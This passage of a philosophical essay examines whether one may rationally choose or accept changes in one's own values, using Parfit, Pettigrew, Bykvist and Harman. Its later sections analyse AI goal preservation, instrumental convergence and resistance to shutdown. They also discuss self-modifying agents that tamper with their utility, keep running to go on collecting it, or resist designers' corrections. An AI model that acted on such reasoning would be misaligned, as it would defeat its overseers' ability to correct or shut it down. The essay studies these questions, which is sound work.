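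The young man might expect to grow wiser. Parfit replies that if the man can predict a particular change of mind and believes it will be an improvement, he has in effect changed his mind already. If he expects to be corrupted, he will trust his present ideals even more. In both cases he relies on his present views. This reply doesn't cover a man who expects to grow wiser without knowing how, and such a man has a good reason not to do anything irreversible.

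It may also seem arrogant to assume that my present values are the best ones. Parfit takes this worry seriously, but points out that it supports much more than concern for one's own later self. If I should distrust my present values because others are as likely to be right, I should give equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as I am, and most of those people aren't my later selves.

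Present values make a much worse standard for matters of taste. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of his book on this problem, describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park full of terrifying rides when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. If only his present taste for thrills counted, he would have a reason to pay for an outing he will probably hate.

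Nagel used a similar example, a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, to argue against the view that all our reasons come from our current desires. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that this view can still account for prudence. Erik, for instance, may already want his ninety-year-old self to enjoy himself. But some people lack such a desire, like Jeremy in *Prudence and Perdurance*, who at 13 doesn't care at all what happens to him at 89 and might not care even after better reflection. If his reasons come only from what he wants now, he seems to have no reason to avoid a wretched old age, though the paper goes on to argue that a theory based on desires can give him one. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer accepts that our future reasons sometimes have authority over what we decide today.

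Erik doesn't disapprove of old men who prefer a quiet afternoon, so he can let his later self choose the outing without going against anything he believes. Nagel's young man would have to help a later self he despises. The case for judging by present values is therefore strong when the values are ideals but weak when they are tastes.

### The person who lives with the result

The best argument for later values is that somebody has to live the life that I choose, and it won't be the person I am today. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, tests this idea on someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. We can give her invented ratings:

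| | How she rates being married | How she rates being single |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 5 | 7 |
| If she stays single | 6 | 3 |

She can't avoid wishing she had chosen differently. Bykvist's solution is to count only how she would feel about each life while leading it, so we compare the 5 in the first row with the 3 in the second. It would be prudent for her to marry, even though she will envy her single friends.

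In another paper, *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns that the problem may go deeper. He argues that anyone who thinks a person's preferences settle which of two lives is better for her, and also that her desires settle how good each life is, risks incoherence. The invented ratings suggest why. If she marries, she will prefer being single, so being single seems better for her. But she will also want her married life more than she would have wanted her single life if she had stayed single, so being married seems better for her.

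The view that later values should judge the choice is hardest to defend when the change would make someone satisfied with very little, or with something bad. The bottle-top collector may rate his life at 9 while he leads it, and a devoted father may rate his at 7, since children cause worry. By Bykvist's test, the father would do well to take the pill. In *From the Perspective of Prudence*, Heathwood (2024) asks, while discussing Dale Dorsey's theory of prudence, whether changing what I want would be as reasonable as changing the world when the world isn't as I want it. If all that matters is that desires and world match, it is hard to see why not. But the father would object that he wants his children to do well, and that losing this desire would not give him what he wants.

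Bykvist has since defended a related view about how well off someone is at different times in his life. On this view, only his attitude to a period while he is living through it counts. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual*, criticises this with numbers for a life like the one Nagel describes, adventurous at first and quiet later:

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| The young self's attitude to it | 10 | −5 |
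| The old self's attitude to it | −3 | 7 |

Bykvist counts only the 10 and the 7. Moreno thinks this is right if the other two numbers are only hypothetical. A young woman who loves grapes would enjoy some now, but she doesn't usually care whether she will eat them at eighty, when she will no longer like them. But the −5 may also reflect a real attitude to the future, as when the young man minds that he will end up staid and rich. Moreno sees no good reason to leave that attitude out when judging how well off he is in his youth, which she would put at 10 − 5 = 5.

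Bykvist gives a counterexample. Suppose a man's youth was bad and his old age is good, and he thinks so at both ages. When young, he rates his youth at −2 and his old age at 2. When old, he rates them at −4 and 4. If we add up the attitudes he holds at each age, his well-being is 0 both times, although his life has surely improved. Moreno answers that if we take the numbers literally, the old man's distress about his past does cancel his pleasure in the present. We find this hard to believe because few people regret a bad time as intensely as they suffered through it. The answer is consistent, but it counts against a theory that accepts it, because we expect a man to be better off once his troubles are over.

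Moreno's distinction also explains how Erik differs from Nagel's young man. Erik's taste for thrills is about his present life, so nothing he wants now conflicts with what he will want at ninety. The young man has a present wish about his later life, and his later self can't cancel that wish just because he is the one living it.

### Giving every self a vote

Pettigrew's own theory gives some weight to the values of all of a person's past, present and future selves. He treats a person making a choice as if she were a group made up of these selves. They may disagree about what is worth having, so the group needs a way to combine their opinions.

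Pettigrew measures how much a self values an outcome, all things considered, by a number called its utility. For an act *a* and a possible state of the world *s*, the group's utility is:

U(a, s) = α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)

The value of the act is then the expected value of that utility:

V(a) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s, a) × U(a, s)

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of selves, counting past, present and future ones.
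- Uᵢ(a, s) is the utility that self number i gives to the outcome of doing a in state s.
- αᵢ is the weight of self number i. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1.
- P(s, a) is how probable the person now thinks s is, supposing that she does a.

A state includes how the person's values develop, so the utilities and even the weights may differ between states. She should choose an act that maximizes V.

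The formula combines the utilities of all the selves but uses only the present self's probabilities. Pettigrew defends this by comparing a person's selves to the members of a group. If one member decides for everyone, the others can't complain that she relied on her own well-informed estimate of the facts, because they all want to get the facts right. But they can complain if she considered only her own goals.

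Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training for the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity only a little more than making her own decisions, so the conservation job would suit her, while police work would frustrate her by leaving her little freedom. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

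We can invent utilities for her. Assume that she is certain how each career would turn out, so that all the probabilities are 1.

| | Past self | Present self | Later self, if she takes this job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Police | 4 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose first that the past self has a weight of 0.2, the present self 0.5 and the later self 0.3.

- Conservation: 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.6
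- Police: 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.0

Aneri should look after the countryside. Suppose instead that the past self has a weight of 0, the present self 0.1 and the later self 0.9.

- Conservation: 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.0
- Police: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4

Changing only the weights means she should now join the police. If we leave out the past self, she should join only when the present self has less than a sixth of the total weight.

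Pettigrew admits that the rule's results can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Someone deciding whether to adopt might treat "I become a parent" as one outcome, or distinguish becoming the parent of a shy child from becoming the parent of an outgoing one. The two descriptions can lead to different choices if she expects to learn more later or isn't sure how her values will develop. He therefore requires the description to include everything that any of her selves will ever care about. This removes the ambiguity, but few people could describe the next thirty years in that much detail.

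### Whose eight is bigger?

The example also assumes that a later self's 9 is more than a present self's 8. But we can represent the same person's values on many different scales by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, just as we can measure the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose the later policewoman gives police work 9 and conservation 4. If we subtract 2 from both numbers, they still represent the same preferences. But with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, police work now scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.6, which is less than 8. Aneri's decision would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

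Pettigrew examines several ways of matching the scales, including the Zero-One Rule, which assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to each self's best. If the two jobs were the only outcomes, Aneri's present self would give conservation 1 and police work 0, and the policewoman would do the opposite. Choosing conservation would leave her values as they are, so it would score 1. Choosing the police would score less than 1 unless her present self had no weight. The rule therefore reverses the second result above. It also cannot represent someone who once cared passionately about her work and now finds everything much the same.

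Another way is to look for fixed points, outcomes that a person values equally all her life, and use them to set a common scale for her earlier and later values, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for temperature. Severe pain might be one. This seems more promising for Aneri, who will go on disliking toothache whichever choice she makes. It works less well where help is most needed, when someone's values change so much that nothing stays fixed.

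### Setting the weights

If the weights reflect how long each self will last, Aneri's thirty years in the police will count for much more than the few months in which she is deciding. If they reflect how similar each self is to the present one, the policewoman's values will count for less because they have changed. Pettigrew mentions similarity and closeness in time as possible grounds for weighting. Someone who agrees with Parfit that psychological connectedness is much of what matters will prefer a rule that considers similarity.

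It is less clear whether past selves should have any weight. Parfit imagines that for fifty years his strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he help save it. Then his taste in architecture changes and he stops caring. If all his desires counted equally, it might be irrational for him to stop paying into a fund to save Venice, even though he no longer wants to pay and never will again. When he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet. He still thinks poetry is worthwhile, but he no longer has the slightest desire to write it, and he finds it hard to believe that he has a strong reason to.

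Pettigrew gives past selves a larger role. His character Blandine spent years practising music when she could have been with her friends, and studied hard at school so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost all interest in music and became devoted to physics. She now has two offers, one to join her friends' band and one to study physics at university. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own pastimes to teach her and wanted her to go to university. He argues that just as Roshni may reasonably let her grandmother's wish tip the balance, Blandine may give some weight to the earlier selves whose sacrifices earned her the place at university.

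The obvious difference is that Roshni's grandmother died without changing her mind, whereas Blandine changed hers. Pettigrew replies that if Blandine is a group of selves, each earlier self also ceased to exist with its values intact. That reply relies on treating her earlier selves as distinct from her present one. If we think of Blandine as one woman who used to love music, we can say that she made the sacrifices herself and is free to disregard them.

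Pettigrew also discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is frightened on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people think Bill shouldn't call one, which seems to show that his past values still count. Pettigrew suggests that Bill's values haven't changed, and that fear is tempting him to act against them. If Bill had come to believe in God years earlier, far fewer people would object to the priest. So before giving weight to new values, we should check that they are values and not a passing state like panic.

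Weighting seems fairest when someone is choosing between decent lives, as Aneri is. It is much less attractive if one of the selves is cruel. When the gentle warder decides whether to take the job, he has no reason to give any weight to the pleasure he would later take in making men beg. Pettigrew could exclude that pleasure, since he says we benefit the dead by fulfilling values it was *permissible* for them to have. But then which values are permissible has to depend on something other than anyone's preferences.

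### Values that hold whatever anyone prefers

Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* uses the name "value-based view" for the view that our reasons come from facts about what is good and never from our desires. This view easily explains why the cruel warder has no reason to become someone who enjoys making prisoners beg. Making them beg is bad, so enjoying it gives him no reason to change, however many years he would spend enjoying it.

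It also makes a change of values much more like a change of belief. Aneri's utilities would be her estimates of how good each career really is, and she would have to ask whether police training teaches people the value of conformity or just gets them used to it. But she can answer only with her present judgement. Parfit makes the same point about Nagel's young man, who can do no better than act on the values he now believes to be valid, even if some values are valid at all times. So someone who believes in independent values will often decide as someone who relies on present values would, though she will be readier to admit that she may be wrong.

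The hardest cases for the value-based view are choices between worthwhile options. Music and physics are both good, and neither is obviously better. Blandine's choice seems to depend on which she cares about, and the view has to explain why that matters if desires give no reasons. A defender can say that it is good to spend one's life on work one loves, but then Blandine's desires are part of what makes one of the lives good.

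Pettigrew objects that the view can't explain why it matters that Roshni's grandmother made sacrifices. If the grandmother's wish is only evidence that education is valuable, it is equally good evidence whether or not she gave anything up. But someone who believes in independent values could count gratitude as one of them.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People who are about to change often take comfort in thinking that they will approve of the change afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why this reasoning can be good in one case and bad in another. When she was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, she realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and rightly concluded that she should. A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby might likewise know that she would love the child and be glad to have had it, but she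 should wait until she is older.

One objection is that the girl's reasoning equally supports waiting, since she would also be glad if she had a different child in her twenties. Harman agrees, but thinks this isn't the whole mistake. The girl might conclude only that having a baby now would be *reasonable*, and she would still be wrong.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that I should prefer something now if I reasonably expect that I will reasonably prefer it later, when I will be no worse at knowing the facts or judging their value. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth. If I know I will have good grounds tomorrow for believing the bridge is unsafe, I should stay off it today. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change without anyone learning anything. Once the girl is a mother, she loves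 a particular child and can reasonably be glad he exists, even if she admits her life would have gone better had she waited. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so her later preference, though reasonable when she has it, gives her no reason to prefer the same thing beforehand.

Harman applies the same argument to parents who could have their baby's deafness treated. If they refuse, they will come to love a deaf adult whose character was largely shaped by deafness, and they will be glad they refused. She thinks they should choose the treatment anyway, because deafness limits a person's life in important ways, though she admits that this is controversial. Even if she is wrong that they should choose it, the example counts against the principle, which implies that parents who have decided to refuse ought to prefer refusing. She only needs to deny that implication.

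Later approval of a choice is still often good evidence for making it. Harman will be glad she worked on her paper because working on it is better than seeing the film, and that is also why she should do it. Later approval isn't good evidence if it will be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from love for someone, or if the person will approve only because she can no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been. Harman's example of the last case is someone who joins the army reserves in peacetime. He now rather likes his laziness and his habit of challenging authority. The army will make him tough and respectful, and he will be glad of the change, but that doesn't show that he should enlist.

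Governments can also make the mistake of justifying a choice by the values it produces. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a policy nudging people towards an option is legitimate if those people judge it to be good for them. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that some nudges pass this test only because they change people's values. For example, people nudged into joining the army reserves might all be glad they joined, including those who had been happy at home.

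### What the reformer can take from this

The reformer's case closely resembles the army example. If she becomes ruthless, she will probably be glad of it and will think her old scruples were weakness. By Harman's reasoning, she can't use that approval to justify the change. She has to justify it by what she can see now, such as the suffering in the prison and the failure of everything else she has tried.

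The person who lives with the result has a claim on the reformer, but a limited one. Bykvist asks what would be prudent, and the reformer isn't trying to be prudent. If the ruthless woman turns out to be lonely and hated, that is a real harm to one person, and the reformer may accept it for the sake of several hundred prisoners. Pettigrew's formula, too, counts only the values of the reformer's own selves, so the prisoners matter only as far as one of those selves cares about them. If she gives a large weight to a later self who will care only about promotion, the formula may favor leaving the prison alone. But it would be strange if the prisoners' claim on her became weaker just because she was going to stop caring about them.

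Pettigrew's Fernando faces a milder version of the reformer's choice. He can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. That later wish is decent, so he has good reason to take it into account, perhaps by giving away less. The reformer should ask whether her later self's other aims will be equally decent. If they will, it is unfair to her later self to plan her whole life around a single reform. If they won't, the reformer has less reason to defer to those aims but much more reason to avoid acquiring them.

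So the reformer can rationally want a later self whose values she rejects, provided that her present values, including her belief in honesty and her horror at the prison, together favour the exchange. But the ruthless woman she becomes can judge by her own values for the same reason. Parfit held that a rational person gives priority to the ideals she has at the time. If closing the prison no longer matters to the ruthless woman, she can give up that aim without being irrational, and the reformer's reasons for creating her won't bind her.

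## Is it irrational to let one's own goals change?

The ruthless woman may be free to drop the reform, but the reformer still cares about it. If the reformer makes a change that she expects to end her interest in the prison, she seems to be working against her own goal. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have generalized this thought into an argument that a rational agent, human or not, will keep its goals.

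The argument goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro asked what we could expect of a highly capable AI system without knowing its goal. He thought that almost any such system would tend to do certain things, such as acquire resources, and that it would also tend to protect the goal itself. As *Instrumental succession* explains, a "drive" in his sense is only a tendency and needn't involve any feeling. Some readers still found the word too human, and Bostrom restated the idea in terms of what is useful. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Money is an everyday example, since it helps whether someone wants to build a chapel or a casino. Bostrom thought that keeping one's goal was another. The argument runs:

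1. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it goes on pursuing it.
2. So keeping a goal is usually a means to achieving it.
3. A rational agent takes suitable means to the goals it has.
4. So a rational agent will usually keep its goals.

The word "usually" allows for exceptions, such as Kavka's defender, who stops caring about harm in order to prevent it. Keeping a goal also makes no difference if the agent can't affect the outcome. A man who wants his club to win the league doesn't improve its chances by remaining a supporter. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. On the simplest account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, so the supporter's loyalty doesn't promote his goal.

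*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a stricter version of the argument while discussing the work of the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig. If a system is concerned only with maximising a certain function, and is intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function, it will never choose that action, because afterwards it would no longer be maximising the original function. People rarely meet either condition, since most of us care about many things at once and are often bad at predicting how a job or a marriage will change us.

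### Gandhi's pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates the argument by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want them to die. He would be pleased with the murders afterwards, but that doesn't tempt him to take the pill.

Gandhi is plainly right to refuse the pill, but perhaps not only because it would defeat his present goal. He also believes that murder is wrong, which gives him a moral reason to refuse. We can remove that moral reason by reversing the example. A man who wants to kill as many people as he can is offered a pill that he knows would make him gentle, so that he would leave his victims alone. If Gandhi should refuse his pill because it would defeat his present goal, the killer should refuse too. Yet few of us would call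 the killer irrational for taking it, and we might even think his choice sensible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what a person has reason to do from what it would be coherent for him to do. The killer has excellent reasons to take the pill, but taking it could still be incoherent given what he wants, and the argument for goal preservation is about coherence.

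Self-interest can also give someone a reason to keep a goal. A man who cares only about his own pleasure might refuse a pill that would make him generous, because he expects to enjoy a generous life less. But an AI system might have no well-being to lose. Bostrom's thesis is supposed to cover such systems, as well as systems with no moral beliefs, so its defenders can't rely on self-interest or morality. They usually also hold that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, so they can't say that an intelligent agent would keep its goal because it saw that the goal was good. They have to show that means-end reasoning alone gives an agent enough reason to keep its goal.

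### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, their name for instrumental rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Bostrom's thesis is about means-rationality, but they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

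Ronya, for example, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she thinks the goal over and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She didn't neglect the goal on Monday, because nobody offered her cake, or on Tuesday, because she no longer had it. Anyone who accuses her of means-irrationality has to find a time when she had the goal and failed to do what it required, and there seems to be no such time.

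Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal is usually rational, because an agent who keeps a goal is normally more likely to achieve it. Ronya would have eaten more cake if she had kept her goal. They deny only that she was instrumentally irrational to drop it. They don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and they leave room for other reasons to keep a goal, such as Gandhi's belief that murder is wrong.

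Their argument fits a common view of what instrumental rationality requires. Suppose a man intends to run a marathon in the spring and knows that he has to train for it. On the "narrow-scope" view, he is required to train because he intends to run. On the "wide-scope" view, he is required either to train or to give up the intention. If he decides in January that he won't run after all, he has met the wide-scope requirement as fully as if he had started training. He may have let down a charity or missed a chance to get fit, but he isn't making a mistake about means. Likewise, Ronya can meet the wide-scope requirement by no longer intending to eat cake.

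### Marian's wall

The obvious objection is that the agent makes the mistake earlier, while she still has the goal. One critic makes this objection with a simplified version of the paper's example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal before the second and never finish. She spends the first day painting but doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half white, but she no longer wants it to be blue.

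According to the timing argument, Marian was not irrational on either day. The critic says she was irrational on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. At that moment she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew she could get a blue wall only by keeping that goal.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. Marian would have been irrational to throw away her brushes on the first evening. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Without brushes, Marian would stand in front of the wall the next day, wanting to finish it and unable to. If she loses the goal instead, she will never fail at a goal she still has.

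The critic replies that this confuses failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it. A man who wants to catch an early flight but can't be bothered to set his alarm is already irrational when he turns out the light, even if a barking dog wakes him in time. Likewise, Marian neglects a means to her goal on the first day, whatever she wants on the second.

The critic has the stronger argument, because the authors' reason for their exception covers too many cases. Suppose the reformer is dying and wants the prison to close next year. She only has to sign the order, but she leaves it on her desk because she can't be bothered to find a pen. When the prison fails to close, she will be dead and have no goals, so she too will never fail to achieve a goal she still has at the time. Yet she has clearly neglected a means to something she wants. The authors could answer that her signature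 is an ordinary means and that they exempt only the goal itself, but then they need another reason for the exemption.

This doesn't show that Ronya was irrational, because she stopped intending to eat cake when she decided to abandon her goal. Marian makes no such decision, but still intends the wall to be blue and lets the intention lapse later. On the first day, she could comply with the wide-scope requirement by pressing the button or by giving up on the blue wall, but she does neither.

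The critic might say that Ronya also made her decision while she still had her goal, so it was a bad means to that goal. But every change of mind starts like this. If a woman planning to drive to Leeds decides to stay at home, we don't accuse her of choosing a poor route. We may still wonder whether Ronya had a reason to change her mind. If she was worried about her teeth, she did. If nothing she cared about counted against the cake, her decision was arbitrary, but that is a different fault from neglecting the means to something one still wants.

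The kind of goal also matters. I may want to go for a swim at five o'clock only if I still feel like it then. If I learn that the urge will have gone by four, I have no reason to try to keep it. Ronya's goal may well be like this, since few people want to eat cake when they no longer feel like it. Other goals don't depend on whether one will go on having them. Parfit's young Russian wanted the peasants to have the land whatever he came to think in middle age. Marian may likewise want the wall to be blue tomorrow even if she has stopped caring by then. If so, losing the goal could prevent her from getting what she wants now.

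The reformer's goal is like the young Russian's. She wants the prison to close even if she stops caring about it. So the timing argument doesn't excuse her for accepting a change that she expects to end her interest in the prison, unless something else she values justifies the change or the prison will close without her help. She can let her interest go if, for example, she has already signed the order or someone reliable will finish the work.

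The timing argument is even weaker as an objection to a prediction. Bostrom's thesis is about what agents are likely to do, and Southan and colleagues deny that a rational agent will *tend* to preserve its goals for the sake of achieving them. That denial doesn't follow from the claim that abandoning a goal is permissible. Suppose an agent chooses whatever best serves its goals. If keeping a goal serves that goal better than dropping it, and none of the agent's other goals favours dropping it, then the agent has a motive to keep it and none to drop it. The agent will probably keep the goal, even if dropping it wouldn't be irrational.

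The convergence thesis alone doesn't establish whether an actual AI system would choose in this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites the timing argument as one of several challenges to the thesis. It examines the related claim that advanced systems will resist shutdown because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, and concludes that this argument needs substantial additional assumptions before it can support serious fears about shutdown. An argument about goal preservation needs similar assumptions about how the system evaluates its future.

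### Adding up the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) state such assumptions precisely in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent acts in the world and also selects its next utility function, which may be the same as its present one. A utility function here assigns a number from 0 to 1 to the history so far.

To compare plans, the agent adds up the utility it expects at each step. Utility in the distant future counts for less, because the sum multiplies each later step by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. If h₁ is the history up to the end of step 1, h₂ the history up to the end of step 2, and so on, there are two ways to calculate the total:

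- by today's function: u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …
- by each function in its turn: u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

The agent starts with the function u₁, selects u₂ at step 1, and selects u₃ at step 2. Everitt and colleagues call an agent *realistic* if it uses its current function and foresees how its later selves would behave. They call it *hedonistic* if it uses each function in turn, because it then aims to rate its situation highly at every step, by whatever standard it has at that step.

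An invented case shows how much depends on this. A machine makes 10 paper clips a day for 10 days, and its utility function gives it one point per clip. On the second morning it can install a new function that gives it 50 points a day for doing nothing, in which case it will make no more clips. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can leave out γ and ignore the upper limit of 1. (Dividing every number by 50 would respect the limit without affecting the comparison.)

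| How the machine calculates | Keeps the clip goal | Drops it after day one |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic: counts clips throughout | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 + 9 × 0 = 10 |
| Hedonistic: counts whatever the current goal rewards | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 + 9 × 50 = 460 |
| Ignorant: counts clips but overlooks the change in its own behaviour | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

The realistic machine keeps the clip goal and the hedonistic one drops it. Everitt and colleagues include the ignorant agent because designers often treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on, and an agent designed this way may not consider that its actions can change the agent itself. Since it expects 100 clips whether or not it changes its goal, it might change the goal, or damage its own circuits, by accident.

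The total of 460 adds 10 points for clips to 450 points for something else, which raises Pettigrew's problem of comparing scales. If the new function gave only 5 points a day, the total would be 10 + 9 × 5 = 55, and the hedonistic machine would keep making clips. The realistic machine avoids this problem because it uses a single scale throughout.

A hedonistic agent does best with a utility function that gives the maximum of 1 to every possible history. The total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Because no plan can exceed this total, installing such a function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues prove. In their example, a generally intelligent system plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and receives a reward for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility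 to 1 for ever, which is the best possible move for a hedonistic system. It may then play terribly, and in the worst case its only aim will be to survive so that it keeps receiving this delusory utility.

A realistic system would leave the command alone, because a later self with a guaranteed utility of 1 would have no reason to look for good chess moves. Everitt and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose the agent's current way of choosing actions is optimal by its original utility function. Switching to one that would do worse in some situation that might arise would lower its expected total utility, so the switch would not be optimal. Any replacement it does choose must therefore also be optimal by the original function, and the same reasoning applies to every later replacement.

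This result is about behaviour, so it doesn't require the goal itself to stay the same. The clip machine could replace "make clips" with "keep this factory running at full speed" if that led it to do the same things. It could also rewrite its own code to run faster. The agent might even come to have bad plans for situations that will never arise. Its goal can change quite a lot, as long as its behaviour still serves the original utility function as well as possible. The result also doesn't rule out other ways of cheating. A chess system that never touches its own utility function might still tamper with the program that reports the score.

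The proof also doesn't show that a rational agent has to be realistic. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original function, and they admit that almost by definition, an agent built to maximise that function does well by this measure. They clarify that Omohundro's argument works only if the agent foresees how a change of goal would affect its behaviour and judges the results by its present goal.

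According to Southan, the timing argument doesn't assume that agents are hedonistic or that they don't look ahead, although some readers have concluded that it must. A hedonistic agent has a positive incentive to change its goal, while the timing argument's conclusion is only that an agent may abandon a goal without violating instrumental rationality. Abandoning a goal needn't satisfy anyone, but on Southan's view it doesn't leave the agent failing at any goal it has. If we count failures this way, the clip machine doesn't fail if it keeps its goal, because it makes all its clips, or if it drops the goal, because making clips is no longer its goal.

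Southan has also suggested that an agent could judge the future by its present goal but regard failures of that goal as irrelevant once the agent no longer has it. My wish to swim at five if I still feel like it fits this description, but the goal of a machine that simply wants there to be as many clips as possible by the tenth day does not. Dropping that goal after day one means 90 fewer clips, and the machine can work this out while it still has the goal. So the timing argument may not need the hedonistic formula, but it seems to need goals that are conditional on the agent still having them.

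### When keeping a goal is a mistake

Everitt and colleagues don't present the realistic agent as ideal, because it protects its original utility function even if that function is bad. If the designers try to correct a mistake in it, the agent will resist. If they intended the function to improve as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. It may also stop trying unfamiliar actions, because experiments usually lower its expected utility, so it may never discover that its picture of the world is wrong.

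A person who protected all her present goals like this would have similar problems. Callard's music student would have to worry that the class might change her taste. But she already wants to appreciate music better than she does now, which gives her a reason to let her taste change. The same may be true of the reformer. If her deepest aim is that the prisoners be treated decently, she can give up her draft order when someone shows her a better plan, and she may even come to think that the prison should be rebuilt instead of closed. The argument for goal preservation gives her a reason to protect her concern for the prisoners and only those parts of her present plan that this concern supports.

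Someone who judges a change entirely by her present goals can still lose them by accident. The result about realistic agents assumes perfect rationality, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it no longer holds for agents whose rationality is limited, as people's certainly is. The reformer might agree to become a harder person only because she is sure she will still want to close the prison, and she might be wrong.

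## When does an agent with different values serve one's ends better?

The reformer could stay as she is and hand the draft order to somebody else, so that she doesn't have to risk relying on her own future character. Political scientists would call her the principal, because she holds the authority, and the person who acts for her the agent. Presumably she should pick an agent who wants what she wants. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, call this the ally principle, which says that, all else equal, principals will rationally delegate more authority to agents who share their preferences.

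Candidates often differ in more than their aims. Much of the theory of delegation uses models in which each possible policy is a point on a line, and everyone has a favourite point and likes a policy less the further it lies from there. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) reports that Bendor and Meirowitz, in *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004), found that the ally principle holds in such models when the candidates are fully informed and differ only in their aims. It can fail if some candidates are more able than others or if they lack information. For example, a friend who loses every argument may do less for the prisoners than a capable stranger.

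Jo shows that the principle can fail even among well-informed candidates, because an agent usually has staff. Suppose a minister wants prisoners locked in their cells for 12 hours a day, while the prison staff want 20. The staff set the hours. The director can overrule them, but he dislikes quarrels enough to accept 3 hours more than he would choose. If the minister appoints a director who agrees with her, the staff will choose 15 hours and he will accept this. If she appoints one who would prefer 9, the staff will choose 12, which is what she wanted.

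The minister does best with a director she disagrees with, because the staff will pull him towards her view. But if the staff retire, or the director comes to enjoy arguing, he will impose his 9 hours.

Gersen and Vermeule also describe an "enemy principle", which holds that a principal sometimes does best to delegate to people who do not share her preferences, or whose preferences she does not yet know. For example, the reformer might ask an official who wants to keep the prison open to count the assaults there. If he reports a high number, the cabinet will believe him more readily than it would one of her friends.

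### One decision or all of them

How far an agent's values can differ from the principal's and still serve her ends depends on how much she delegates. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for people who delegate to AI systems, but its examples include financial advisers and doctors. The paper considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close the agent's values are to the principal's, and the agent's "reach", meaning the options open to it. It assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which real people and AI systems do only roughly.

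When the principal and the agent have the same values, the agent's better information is a good reason to delegate. In one example, the principal thinks two possibilities are equally likely and must bet on one. She gains 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, so her own choice has an expected value of 0. The agent gives the first possibility a probability of 80% when it is true, and the second a probability of 90% when that is true. The agent will therefore always bet on the right possibility, so letting it choose is worth 1.

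Being willing to hand over every possible decision requires much more. Even if the two share all their values, the principal must have what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust, which means that whenever she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she comes to expect that too. If their values may differ, she must also be ready to side with the agent's preferences, as few people are even with a spouse. For every pair of acts, if she would prefer one to the other after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too.

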